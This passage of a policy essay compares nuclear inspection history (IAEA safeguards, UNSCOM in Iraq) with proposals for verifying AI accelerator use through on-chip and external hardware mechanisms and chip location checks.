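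The United States began transferring these inspections to the IAEA in 1963, starting with Japan. In 1964 it opened a commercial reactor in Massachusetts to IAEA inspectors. West Germany and Japan still worried during the NPT negotiations that inspections would expose industrial secrets and burden only states without nuclear weapons. President Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to put American civilian nuclear facilities under the same safeguards. The standard agreement that followed limited routine inspections to agreed points in each plant. Most states have since accepted such agreements.

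This history is good evidence that countries can come to accept a check that was first imposed on them. It is weaker evidence that inspectability alone is enough to win acceptance, because the United States also gave up control of the inspections and accepted some at home. Consent and the ability to check improved together, so it is unclear from this case which mattered more.

The weapons inspections that the UN Security Council imposed on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War are a less encouraging example. The inspectors uncovered and dismantled much of Iraq's secret weapons work, so coerced verification can be effective. But in early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection body, UNSCOM, to spy on Iraq for its own purposes. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, and the Security Council replaced it later that year. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors long before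 these reports, so the spying was not the only reason for the breakdown.

Chip use is also harder to inspect than uranium enrichment. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, whereas inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace of a forbidden computation. They would have to rely on records from the chips or attached devices, and would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with them. The problem is smaller for location checks, because an inspector can visit the data centre and see whether the chip is there.

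**How a coerced feature could become acceptable**

No chip feature has moved from export controls to a treaty, so there is no direct test of whether coercion makes a feature less acceptable. The nuclear example suggests that it does, but not permanently if the state that imposed the feature later shares control of it. For accelerators, this would mean sharing control of the keys, landmark servers and firmware updates.

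Researchers have proposed several designs that would reduce the need for trust:

- Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each supply a security processor for the same accelerator. If the processors' outputs did not match, the device would lock. Duplicating the parts might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price, and both sides would still have to trust the casing around them.
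- Baker and colleagues describe external devices that both sides would vet and then attach to existing accelerators to monitor the data passing between them. A treaty could then avoid relying on an American feature inside the chip, but developers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these technologies.
- *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends that early versions only verify what a chip has done, with no way to force updates on its owner. It warns that states could see binding rules enforced by the chip itself as a violation of their sovereignty.

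The last recommendation would be hard to reconcile with an export rule that let the Commerce Department demand new mechanisms later. Buyers who had agreed to a location check could then receive an update that added another mechanism.

The choice of design is fairly urgent. Ansari cites an estimate that more advanced on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If the United States introduced a feature that only it could control, a replacement could take most of a decade.

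Location records could be useful even if a rival did not trust the feature that produced them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that hidden chips are the hardest part of the problem, especially when an agreement begins. Using figures from Epoch AI, they report that researchers have traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a particular company. They attribute another 1.12 million to China, which leaves about 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. Location checks on exports could reduce the number in this last group. But because the Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States, its records would omit the chips China would most want to locate.
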